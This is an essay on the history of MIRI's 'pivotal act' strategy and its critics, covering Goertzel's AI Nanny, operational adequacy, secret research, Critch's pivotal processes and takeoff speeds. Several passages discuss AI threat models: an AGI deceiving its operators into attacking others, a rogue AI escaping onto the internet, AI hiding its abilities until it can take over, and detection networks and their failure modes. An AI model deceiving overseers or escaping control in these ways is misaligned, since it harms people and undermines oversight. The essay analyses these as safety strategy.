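The risk adds up too. If each act has an independent 5% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one of the seven does is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 30%. The job may also become harder. If better algorithms halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI every two years, a project at the end of the period needs only about a thousandth as many as at the beginning. The AI then has to find much smaller projects, run by people who have had years to learn how to hide them.

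In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading AI developers would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. By his reasoning, a pivotal act that destroyed hardware but left research alone would also only postpone the deadline.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai wants a delay because humans are terrible at philosophical progress and strategic thinking compared with how quickly they invent things. If people need time for these as well as for the technical problem, twenty years may not be enough.

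Uploading avoids most of this arithmetic by speeding up the researchers. If they succeed before the nearest rival finishes, the operators need only one act. If they don't, the operators also have to hold the rival back, and must again work out for how long.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel had already proposed an AI that would stay and enforce the delay. He had rejected the institute's "Scary Idea" in 2010, but he worried about what small groups might do with AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that it would let people do more damage with fewer resources, and that humans would become less able to keep watch. He also thought permanent restraint would be undesirable, so his AI would look after humanity while it "grew up" and then leave.

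The AI Nanny would be about as much more intelligent than humans as humans are than apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, and helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel chose that limit for convenience and said he had no idea what would happen afterwards, since the purpose of the delay was to work that out.

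Goertzel developed the idea in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Like the later plan, his proposal has an AI hold back dangerous technology while people decide about the long-term future. It is more open about how long this would take. Its 200 years is ten times the twenty that alignment needs in the earlier example, so nobody would have to repeat anything. But the Nanny would be in charge of much of the world for those two centuries instead of doing one bounded job, which makes it more like a Sovereign with a fixed term.

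This makes its goals much harder to specify. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had rejected a similar objection as implausible because he thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was keeping an AI's goals stable through radical self-improvement, which the Nanny wouldn't undergo.

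Goertzel's answer deals with stability but doesn't settle which goals to choose. To know what an informed majority would oppose, the Nanny has to predict what people would think under conditions that don't exist, as CEV does on a larger scale. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect way to specify its goals. He wanted it to be open-minded when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood them, but accepted that it might misunderstand this instruction too. If it did, its builders might have to live with the mistake for 200 years.

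### Whether a weak AI could do it

The plan would be much less dangerous if an AI too weak to hurt anyone, even with bad goals, could carry out the pivotal act. In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that nobody had found a pivotal act that such an AI could perform, and that there was no reason to expect one to exist.

Yudkowsky argued that the people running other AI projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If the careful project could stop them by ordinary means, it wouldn't need to wait for an AI. So the AI has to do something its operators couldn't work out how to do themselves. He thought any AI able to do this on the scale required would be dangerous unless somebody had successfully aligned it.

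The last step doesn't always follow, because people may be unable to do something for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose checking every large data centre in the world would take 500,000 trained inspectors, and there are only 5,000. Enough copies of an AI no cleverer than an ordinary inspector could fill the gap. But governments would have to let the copies in, and governments willing to do that would already be close to an agreement. An AI like this could make an agreement much easier to enforce, but it couldn't stop a country that refused to join.

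An AI might also be far better than people at one harmless subject. Yudkowsky conceded this in his conversation with Ngo, where he imagined aliens who would save the world in return for a mathematical proof. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* gives theorem proving as a non-example because it is unclear how anyone would turn it into a pivotal act. But whether a similar opportunity exists is a question of fact. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the case of the boxed Oracle, which he said the institute would make a high priority if somebody found a spectacularly clever use for it.

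Nobody has named a weak pivotal act, and this is therefore some evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger the more thoroughly people have looked. But Yudkowsky believes that all the known acts are politically unacceptable, which gives researchers a reason to avoid the subject in public, and anyone who did find a weak act might keep it secret.

His argument from training is harder to answer. An AI can learn a task by trial and error if it can practise safely and easily millions of times, but no known pivotal act allows this. An AI couldn't learn to destroy all the GPUs through repeated failures, for example, because people would notice the first one. The AI has to learn from safer tasks and then behave well in a situation it has never met, where a mistake could kill everybody.

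Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. He said he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from certain extinction to any real chance that someone would survive, and that reducing the risk below 5% would then take only slightly more work.

### Whether an international ban counts

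In the 2025 discussion of Dai's post, Oliver Habryka said that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, namely an international ban on AI that might lead to a programme of human enhancement. He said of his own work, "I am working on pivotal acts all day!" The commenter who had suggested making billions replied that MIRI had previously used the term more narrowly, believing that a pivotal act required an aligned Task AI and rejecting suggestions such as "weak nanotech".

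Both commenters can be right, since Habryka was describing the definition and the other was describing what people at the institute believed. Arbital's definition does not require an AI, and the first potential pivotal act on Arbital's list is human enhancement, with no mention of who or what carries it out. So Dai's plan to raise human intelligence before building AI would count as a pivotal act if the enhancement was large enough.

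A ban is less clearly pivotal. It most resembles a world government that monitors dangerous technologies, which Arbital considers borderline. MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to the *Summary* (2026). Such a limit helps only while governments enforce it. The ban and human enhancement would together be pivotal if the ban lasted long enough for enhanced people to solve alignment. If it collapsed after five years and nobody had used the time, it would only have delayed the danger.

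Part of the dispute is whether "pivotal act" is a polite name for taking over the world. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes C. Mayer complained that many people understood the term that way. Habryka thought that none of Arbital's examples fitted that description. His opponent pointed out that the article on Task AI acknowledges how much power the AI's operators would have. Whether one group may use such power without the world's consent is a separate question from whether an act is pivotal.

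### The case for dropping the term

One commenter on Raemon's post wanted people to stop using the term. They thought it drew an artificial line between actions that count and actions that don't, and encouraged people to invent heroic rescues. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread, rather than through one enormous intervention. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the plant safely, but most of the safety of power stations comes from routine measures.

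The same commenter expected the AI industry itself to create some pressure towards safety, because aligned systems may work and sell better. They didn't claim this would be enough, but thought such forces could grow strong without any single event that looked important at the time. They challenged defenders of the term to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

Another commenter replied that AGI is new, so the rarity of such acts in the past is weak evidence about it. They expected AGI to destroy the world unless people deliberately prevented it, and saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future. They argued that general advice about complex systems could be right in most cases but fatally wrong in this one. They also thought people who avoided naming a specific act could feel hopeful without having to plan.

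An example with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity each year. The chance of surviving fifty years is then about 0.5%. A safety measure that cuts the yearly risk by a fifth raises this to about 1.5%, too small a gain to be pivotal. But ten such measures, if their effects multiply, cut the yearly risk to about 1.1% and raise the chance of survival to 58%. Small changes can therefore add up to a large one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason, such as one country refusing to adopt any of them.

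Even with all ten in place, humanity has a 42% chance of being destroyed within fifty years, and the danger continues after that. Raemon was unsure whether people needed the idea of a single decisive act, but thought a set of plans should together at least end the acute risk period. The commenter who wanted to drop the term agreed that it was worth asking what safe end state a plan was meant to reach.

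## The project that was to build it, 2017 to 2020

An AI can carry out a pivotal act only if the project that builds it is careful enough to align it and far enough ahead to finish first. In 2017, MIRI thought no such project existed. That year it described what a project like this would need and began research that might make one possible.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published in April, reported that the staff had also come to think AGI was more likely to arrive early. One reason was that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had gone from being no match for the weakest professionals to dominating the best in a few months, without a large new idea. The staff still gave medium-to-high odds that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But they thought that if it came sooner, the companies already in the lead would probably build it, so MIRI wanted closer relations with DeepMind and OpenAI.

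### Reasoning backwards from a good future

MIRI (2017) published its picture of how things might go well on 1 December 2017, in a post asking for donations. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely bring that about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
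2. To avoid deciding this in a hurry, people first need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve the rest of the alignment problem.
3. The stable period can't begin until somebody ends the acute risk period.
4. Ending it takes some new technology.
5. A Task AI develops the technology, because MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
6. That AI is a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities the job requires.
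7. The project that builds it has a lead over its rivals and understands how every part of the system works.
8. To make such understanding possible, leading developers choose designs that are easy to understand and align from the start.

MIRI meant its own research to help with the last step. It expected that most other designs would take years to make safe afterwards, which was more time than a project with a short lead would have.

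The list gives the route that would best explain a good future if one happens, but it isn't a forecast that one will. As a made-up example, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a good future, including a 6% chance of reaching one through a careful project with a limited AI. That route would account for most of the good futures, even though the chance of reaching one that way is only 6%. MIRI thought some less likely routes also deserved resources, but didn't name them.

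Some readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do the least safety work they could get away with. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, corrected this in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He wrote that developers should work extremely hard on safety and also leave out every ability they don't need, because each one is one more thing to align. He thought a good design should fail safely even if the AI turns out much smarter than intended, so developers shouldn't rely on the system being weak.

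In 2022, MIRI published Yudkowsky's 2017 document *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, and the question of whether a limited AI would be easier to align came up again. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI, suspected that it might be harder. MIRI's test case was an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. Kosoy argued that "what this agent wants" may have a short mathematical definition, whereas "no undesirable side effects" involves a lot of hidden complexity. Yudkowsky replied that people don't know their own utility function, and that an AI would have to extract their preferences about situations far outside its training.

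Bensinger's answer depended more on time than on which problem was harder in theory. He expected the first builders of AGI to have a few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world, and he didn't think anyone could get CEV working that fast. He hoped instead for an AI that thinks only about a few cubic feet of space, where it builds one machine. Such an AI would be unlikely to deceive its operators or improve itself, since it wouldn't think about either.

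The researcher John Wentworth objected that an AI could ignore the rest of the world and still change it. For example, nanotechnology operating inside a one-metre cube might give off as much heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger thought people could guard against this if the AI was only slightly superhuman, perhaps by putting it in Antarctica, because waste heat isn't designed to escape their notice. But he didn't know what research would let anybody control what an AI thinks about.

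### What an adequate project would need

MIRI first called the project in its plan "strategically adequate" and later "operationally adequate". In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote down what this meant after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. He had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good therefore had nowhere to go.

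Yudkowsky graded projects on six dimensions. A grade of "token" meant that a project had made only a symbolic effort, and "improving" meant that it had done something real but not enough. He cared mainly about whether a project was adequate.

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose aligning AGI, or want one in every household, don't control the project | A contract gives the technology to the group that understands alignment, not to the board | The whole board understands the danger and accepts that technical leaders may erase the AI |
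| Closure (keeping ideas secret) | Staff can decline to publish, at some personal cost | A closed group keeps its work secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Staff encrypt their work and sign confidentiality agreements | A major government can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
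| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't talk about how good it would be to be dictator | Leaders openly favour being nice to people and building a good civilisation | Leaders are committed to something like CEV in the long run, and to not harming humanity before then |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI won't automatically obey them | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong | Someone who can invent deep safety measures runs the technical work with almost unlimited authority |
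| Resources | The project can attract more money and good researchers | It can reach an unusual goal a year before the field | It has a two-year lead over everybody else |

The standards for secrecy are based on Yudkowsky's expectation that the project would spend at least a year with an AGI that it couldn't yet use safely for a pivotal act. During that year, anybody with the code could remove the safety measures, turn the AI up to full power and destroy the world. Even without the code, a rival who learned the main ideas might need only a tenth of the labour to build an unsafe version. So a two-year lead leaves a margin of at most a year, which a single leak could use up.

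The table's requirements for the leaders' values follow from the weakness of the first Task AI. Yudkowsky thought it couldn't defend anyone against a real superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop other projects from building one. Everything people later wanted to do with AGI, including uploading and CEV, would then need the operators' permission. If the operators decided that uploaded people weren't people, nearly everyone who ever lived might have no rights, which Yudkowsky thought could be much worse than a universe full of paperclips.

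Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement because people who lack it can't tell who has it, so a billionaire or government starting a new project would probably choose the wrong experts and not notice. He wrote that success here "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", with Paul Christiano as a partial exception. He thought Christiano's scheme would require far too many resources, but it was the only other work he had seen that tried to give a complete account of why an AGI would be safe. He recommended that anyone who insisted on finding somebody else start with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than an expert in machine learning.

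A project can't make up for a bad grade on one dimension with good grades on the others. If a project graded "adequate" on secrecy merges with one graded only "improving", the merged project is graded "improving", which Yudkowsky counted as inadequate. One commenter pointed out that even adequate secrecy wouldn't stop researchers from resigning and using what they had learned to start a competing company. Another suggested testing staff by offering someone a bonus for getting a secret out of another department, to see whether anyone there reported the questions.

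### DeepMind and OpenAI by this standard

In 2017 Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a project with adequate resources. It had many excellent researchers, and tools that it didn't share. If it also formed a closed group with good security, trustworthy leaders and the right mindset, he thought it might be possible to save the world. He blamed Elon Musk for making this harder by starting an arms race and a fashion for openness.

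Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was further behind in several ways. He considered its safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, but as far as he knew, none of it would apply to a serious AGI. If he had a lot of money and wanted to turn OpenAI into a serious contender, he would probably start a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass a screening.

He also described a single worldwide project with far more computing power than anyone else and at least ten extra years to work on safety. But he called this "unrealistic" and told readers not to attempt it, since they would only create a more dangerous competitor under leaders they couldn't trust.

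These verdicts are Yudkowsky's opinions, and he gives little evidence beyond public events and his impressions of the people. The mindset grade is especially hard to check. If only people with the right mindset can recognise it, an outsider can't tell whether Yudkowsky is judging it correctly or just preferring people who think as he does. The grades for security and command are more useful to outsiders, who can find out whether a company screens its staff or whether its board can overrule the safety team. In 2022 Bensinger thought no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six.

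### New foundations for AI

In its new research, MIRI tried to find AI designs that a careful project could understand. Developers train a deep learning system by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a network little by little to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the reasoning that results, and it is hard to inspect. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, compared this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. An AI might likewise end up with different goals from the ones its developers trained it for.

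MIRI therefore looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would apply as broadly but be transparent from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. Soares warned that the researchers' methods wouldn't be classifying images any time soon. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make very easy to understand, and tested some alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

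The aim was what Soares called deconfusion, or being able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A Go program, for example, seems unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about the board. This suggests that some dangers begin when an AI reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. Ancient hunters reasoned well about the world without knowing any physics, so an AI presumably doesn't need an accurate model of physics either. He thought researchers couldn't state the alignment problem precisely until they could answer such questions.

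This work needed programmers as well as mathematicians. In December 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers. It had already hired Jesse Liptrap from Google and Nick Tarleton, who had written about CEV in 2010. MIRI later recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. A $3.75 million grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) dates to October 2017, helped pay for the expansion.

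### Why MIRI kept the results private

In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep the exploratory work private at least until late that year. By November 2018 it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it kept results internal unless someone decided to release them.

Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer, so a programmer knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and publishing a discovery like that would do no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

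This uncertainty also affected the researchers' thinking. Soares and others noticed that they avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They also noticed that they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed not to share anything, because they could have an idea first and worry later about whether to publish it. Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas, just as most physicists could skip Michael Faraday's laboratory notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

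He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and persuade donors, who couldn't see what they were paying for. Outside researchers working on the same problems would also lose a collaborator.

Some readers wanted a fuller account of the strategy. One, Issa, pointed out that the promised explanations of the 2017 plan hadn't appeared. Bensinger replied that parts of it were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was happy with. A follow-up comment said that MIRI hadn't even explained why it had moved from a Sovereign to a limited AI.

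The secrecy policy also conflicted with the plan, because research on better designs could help only if the people building AGI eventually used it. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on the results. Secrecy made more sense if AGI was decades away, because a dangerous idea would have time to spread, but MIRI had adopted the policy soon after deciding that AGI might be close. Soares answered that the staff disagreed about timing and that he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

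### What MIRI disclosed when the research failed

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly for how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He didn't know whether it had failed because the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

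Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for something new. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI didn't plan to join other people's work because it remained pessimistic about most of their approaches. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, compared with about $1.9 million in 2017.

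MIRI had made public the project's general aims, its programming language, some of its staff and its verdict on the project. It hadn't published the designs it tried, the experiments, or how much progress would have been enough to continue. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of the old problem of how an AI could trust a successor that reasons as it does, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

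Researchers elsewhere therefore learned that MIRI had lost hope in one way of building AI, but they didn't learn enough to avoid MIRI's mistakes. The admission is good evidence that the work went badly, since MIRI had every reason to tell its donors otherwise, but only weak evidence that nobody could make the approach work. Outside reviewers might have been able to tell whether the theory was bad or the project was badly run, but the policy had kept the work from most of them.

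MIRI published other work in 2020, including Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. But it warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

The public documents of these years mostly suggest that someone other than MIRI would build the AGI. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger wrote that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". He explained that the eight steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that some readers had mistaken them for its own plan. In the fundraising post itself, MIRI said it aimed to share its insights with leading developers. In 2018 Soares imagined handing over unfinished research if a project with good motives and adequate security approached MIRI.

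Yudkowsky's private document suggests otherwise. If a project needs a technical leader with almost unlimited authority, and only Yudkowsky, Soares or possibly Christiano could do the job, then at least one of them would need a central role. He also imagined himself and Christiano working on the same project. But he could have meant that DeepMind should put them in charge of its safety work. His advice on reforming DeepMind and OpenAI would make little sense if he had ruled this out.

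Participants' memories don't settle whether MIRI had decided to build the AI itself. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a participant who appears to be Jessica Taylor recalled that people at MIRI discussed using a Task AI for uploading or nanotechnology. She said they expected whoever built AGI first to be so far ahead that a limited AI could do the job even if its limits made it much less efficient. She didn't claim that MIRI had decided to build the AI, and she was unsure how much influence MIRI thought it would have, which she said the secrecy made harder to know.

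Oliver Habryka, who doubts that MIRI planned to build the AI, says he understands the confidential years much less well. He finds it plausible that MIRI was more interested in building an aligned AI itself in those years. Another commenter, who moved to the Bay Area in 2015, thought the goal was to prepare the theory so that, when the field came close to AGI, somebody could use it to build a minimal AGI that would shut down AI research. Wei Dai believes that a modified form of the old plan to build a world-altering AI survived well beyond 2013, though he hasn't looked for evidence of how long it lasted.

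Most likely, MIRI wanted to work out how to build a safe AGI, and Yudkowsky at least wanted a say in how somebody built it, but there was no settled plan for which organisation would do so. The evidence that MIRI intended to build one itself is weaker than for the years before 2014, when Yudkowsky said publicly that the "someone" who would build it was "us". MIRI's budget of a few million dollars also wouldn't have paid for a project with a two-year lead over DeepMind, unless the new foundations had turned out to be much better than anyone outside MIRI expected.

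## Objections to one group acting alone, and the replies

Whichever organisation built the Task AI, a few people would use it to stop everyone else's AGI projects, probably without asking first. Several critics objected to this even assuming the AI would work. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought that a group could do harm merely by intending to stop other projects this way.

### Harm from the intention alone

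In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch imagines an institution that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts a method as force if it violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to, even if nobody gets hurt. The institution might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that find and break their chips. It might have an AI generate media campaigns until a competitor is shut down by law, or it might demonstrate its power and tell competitors to stop "or else".

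Such an institution has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Critch expects them to work badly with other organisations, which will start to avoid them. He also expects them to distrust each other. As the team grows and people come and go, it becomes less clear who counts as "us", and a new employee with ordinary opinions may look like someone who will betray the plan. If the team ever controls a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

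Competitors will probably hear about the plan, because people change jobs. They may then fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They also have a stronger reason to reach AGI first and to take risks to do so. Critch predicts all this but names no laboratory where it has happened. By his account, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't seem to accept the idea in 2022, so nobody could observe its effects there. A group can't avoid this harm by never carrying out the plan, because competitors only have to believe the plan exists to be afraid of it.

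Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan in three steps:

1. AGI could kill everybody unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepts the first step, and the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". The third doesn't follow, because the group has other options. Long before it has an AGI, it will probably have systems that do surprising things, and it can show these to influential outsiders who didn't believe such systems were possible. The outsiders can then help to regulate AI.

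Critch thinks humanity should develop weapons that can disable computers quickly without explosives, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. But he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build or use them. An AGI that directs an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its operators, and the developers would be attacking their competitors.

One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts had considered asking governments for help and expected it to fail, so they weren't making a logical mistake. Saying that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help someone worried about extinction if they can't get the United Nations to care. As the commenter put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter thought the biggest disagreement was over whether such institutions can be persuaded, because people who think they can be mostly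 oppose unilateral acts already.

Another commenter argued that any realistic plan needs both political skill and the ability to build aligned AI, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. At the extremes, somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need political skill, and somebody who already ruled the world wouldn't need an AI. Critch liked this argument. The commenter added that a shock like COVID-19 doesn't make politicians any cleverer but can change their priorities, so it helps to have met the officials and prepared the plans beforehand.

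A third commenter questioned the second step, which Critch had accepted. The commenter argued that the leading project could use its safe AI to develop vaccines against engineered viruses, help countries reach agreements, and threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, all without stopping anyone in advance. But the commenter later noticed that less careful projects might overtake the one that was supposed to protect everybody, because safety takes time and money.

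### Spreading the job over many institutions

Critch set out his alternative in June 2022 in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which accepts Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act and treats it as a reason for no single group to attempt one. Critch calls the large change itself a pivotal outcome, which can come about through a pivotal act by one institution alone or a pivotal process to which many institutions each contribute a part.

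Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. It also gains a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One group of companies might design these devices, and various states might install them in their own territory. Critch admitted that the example needed much more detail to be adequate.

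He thought a process would be safer because it changes the world a piece at a time. It requires much more coordination, but he thought it would be easier in one respect, because no single group would alarm others with plans for the whole world and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like "villains", a word he took from John Wentworth. A chief executive who employs developers willing to break into other companies has to wonder whether one of them will walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the chief executive.

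Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal was too vague to compare with his own. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank that such things are frightening, whereas a process can seem less frightening simply because nobody has described it.

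Yudkowsky didn't say in this comment that a politically acceptable version was impossible. Another commenter suggested he might mean that nobody could currently name one, which would fit his earlier view that every known pivotal act was politically unacceptable.

I think Yudkowsky asks a good question about countries that refuse. Many states can share the work of building the emitters, but if one nuclear power refuses to allow them on its territory, the others must either leave a gap or attack it. Critch could answer that the others would at least make this choice together, which is less frightening than a private company making it for them.

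A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems examined whether the network could be secure. A group of computers could inspect internet traffic and send warnings in a fixed, encrypted format to a central computer with no other outside connection. Each machine would also send a regular signal, so that an attacker couldn't switch it off unnoticed. People would review every warning before anyone acted on it. The commenter thought designers could limit the damage from hacking, and was more worried about whether anyone could recognise a rogue AI from its traffic.

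If the network checks a billion computers every day and wrongly identifies a rogue AI only once in a billion checks, it will still raise about one false alarm a day. If the emitters fire automatically, each one will destroy an innocent company's equipment, possibly in another country. Human reviewers could prevent most of this, but waiting for them would give a real rogue AI more time.

Another participant pointed out that if the designers never update the detection software, it has to recognise kinds of AI that nobody had built when they wrote it. They could keep updating it, but then a rogue AI could attack the people who write the updates. An immune system may still be possible, but it is clearly not a mild alternative to a pivotal act.

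### Whether it is safer to rule acts out

The commenter who had suggested using uploaded researchers to monitor AGI projects welcomed pivotal processes but didn't want people to rule out pivotal acts. The commenter argued that a plan with many steps and participants is harder to check for mistakes, and that committees may delay it until it is useless.

The commenter also distinguished making a project safer from making the world safer. When the US Food and Drug Administration restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself while leaving everyone exposed to a careless one. The commenter favoured slowing down the whole field in 2022. But once a careful project has an AGI and is trying to align it, extra steps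 slow down only that project, and its rivals may catch up.

Someone else put more hope in many small changes, and guessed that planned pivotal acts had only a 2–5% chance of being the solution. They also thought that on LessWrong the stigma instead fell on gradual plans, which people tended to dismiss as too optimistic.

An invented example shows why the two disagree about preparing an act. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them governments and companies could end the danger together, and in the other 20 only a pivotal act would work. A group that prepares an act succeeds in a quarter of the 20, which saves 5 futures. But the fear it causes ruins cooperation in a tenth of the 80, which loses 8, so the preparation does more harm than good. If the proportions are reversed and 80 futures need an act, the same group saves 20 and loses 2. Public discussion should do less harm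 than preparation, since an argument on a website frightens people less than a team planning to act.

### How the argument depends on the speed of takeoff

Critch's objection applies even if one project could overpower all the others. Paul Christiano doubted that any project would be able to. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".

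Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, with AI systems doing research much as people do and slowly getting better at it. He predicts that before anyone has an AI that can build nanotechnology and defeat humanity, others will have AIs that are nearly as good. Those earlier systems will already have either transformed research or killed everyone in a less dramatic way. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to hide its abilities until it can take over, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which works against any system that holds back.

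Paul Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a slow takeoff in the 2021 conversations. He mostly expected the economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a pivotal act. Suppose a single number measures an AI's capability, and that AI becomes useful for alignment research at 10 and could destroy humanity at 100. Suppose also that the leading laboratory is six months ahead, but its AI does only limited jobs and waits for approval, which makes it a quarter as effective as an unrestricted AI of equal capability. The pace of progress is constant within each row.

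| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with its rivals' | The same, after the cost of the limits | Time between useful and dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 0.35 times | 3.3 years |
| Month | 64 times | 16 times | 3.3 months |
| Week | 67 million times | 17 million times | 23 days |

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead is too small for the leader to overpower everyone else, and its limited AI is less effective than the unrestricted ones its rivals use. Christiano had already warned on Arbital that waiting for human approval would make an AI slow. At that pace of growth, everyone also has more than three years in which AI can help with safety before it becomes dangerous.

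Fast progress makes a pivotal act more feasible and the alternatives less so. If capability doubles every week, the leader can accept the limits and still be far ahead. But researchers have only 23 days to use AI for anything else, and no government will pass a law in that time.

The middle row is harder for both sides. A lead of 16 times might be enough for an act, and three months might be enough for some useful research. Christiano doesn't rule out something like this. He thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable, but sees "a real chance" that it will take months. Yudkowsky estimated that, in the best case, there would be between three months and two years when only a few groups had AGI, and somebody would have to use that time to prevent a catastrophe.

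### Many smaller uses of AI

Christiano thinks aligned AIs could lower the risk without any decisive act. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, an aligned AI could find and repair the insecure computers that an unaligned AI would take over, or earn the easy profits that would have paid for the unaligned AI's expansion. Each repair would slightly reduce an unaligned AI's opportunities.

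In the 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested two political uses of AI. One was to monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce evidence of the danger that would frighten world leaders into holding AI back. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky wouldn't consider either sufficient.

These ideas depend on AI being useful before it is dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks an AI good enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and Christiano thinks he is probably wrong. Christiano argues that by the time AIs can double the speed of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. People could check the results, because in almost every field verifying good work is much easier than producing it. He accepts that this doesn't guarantee a solution.

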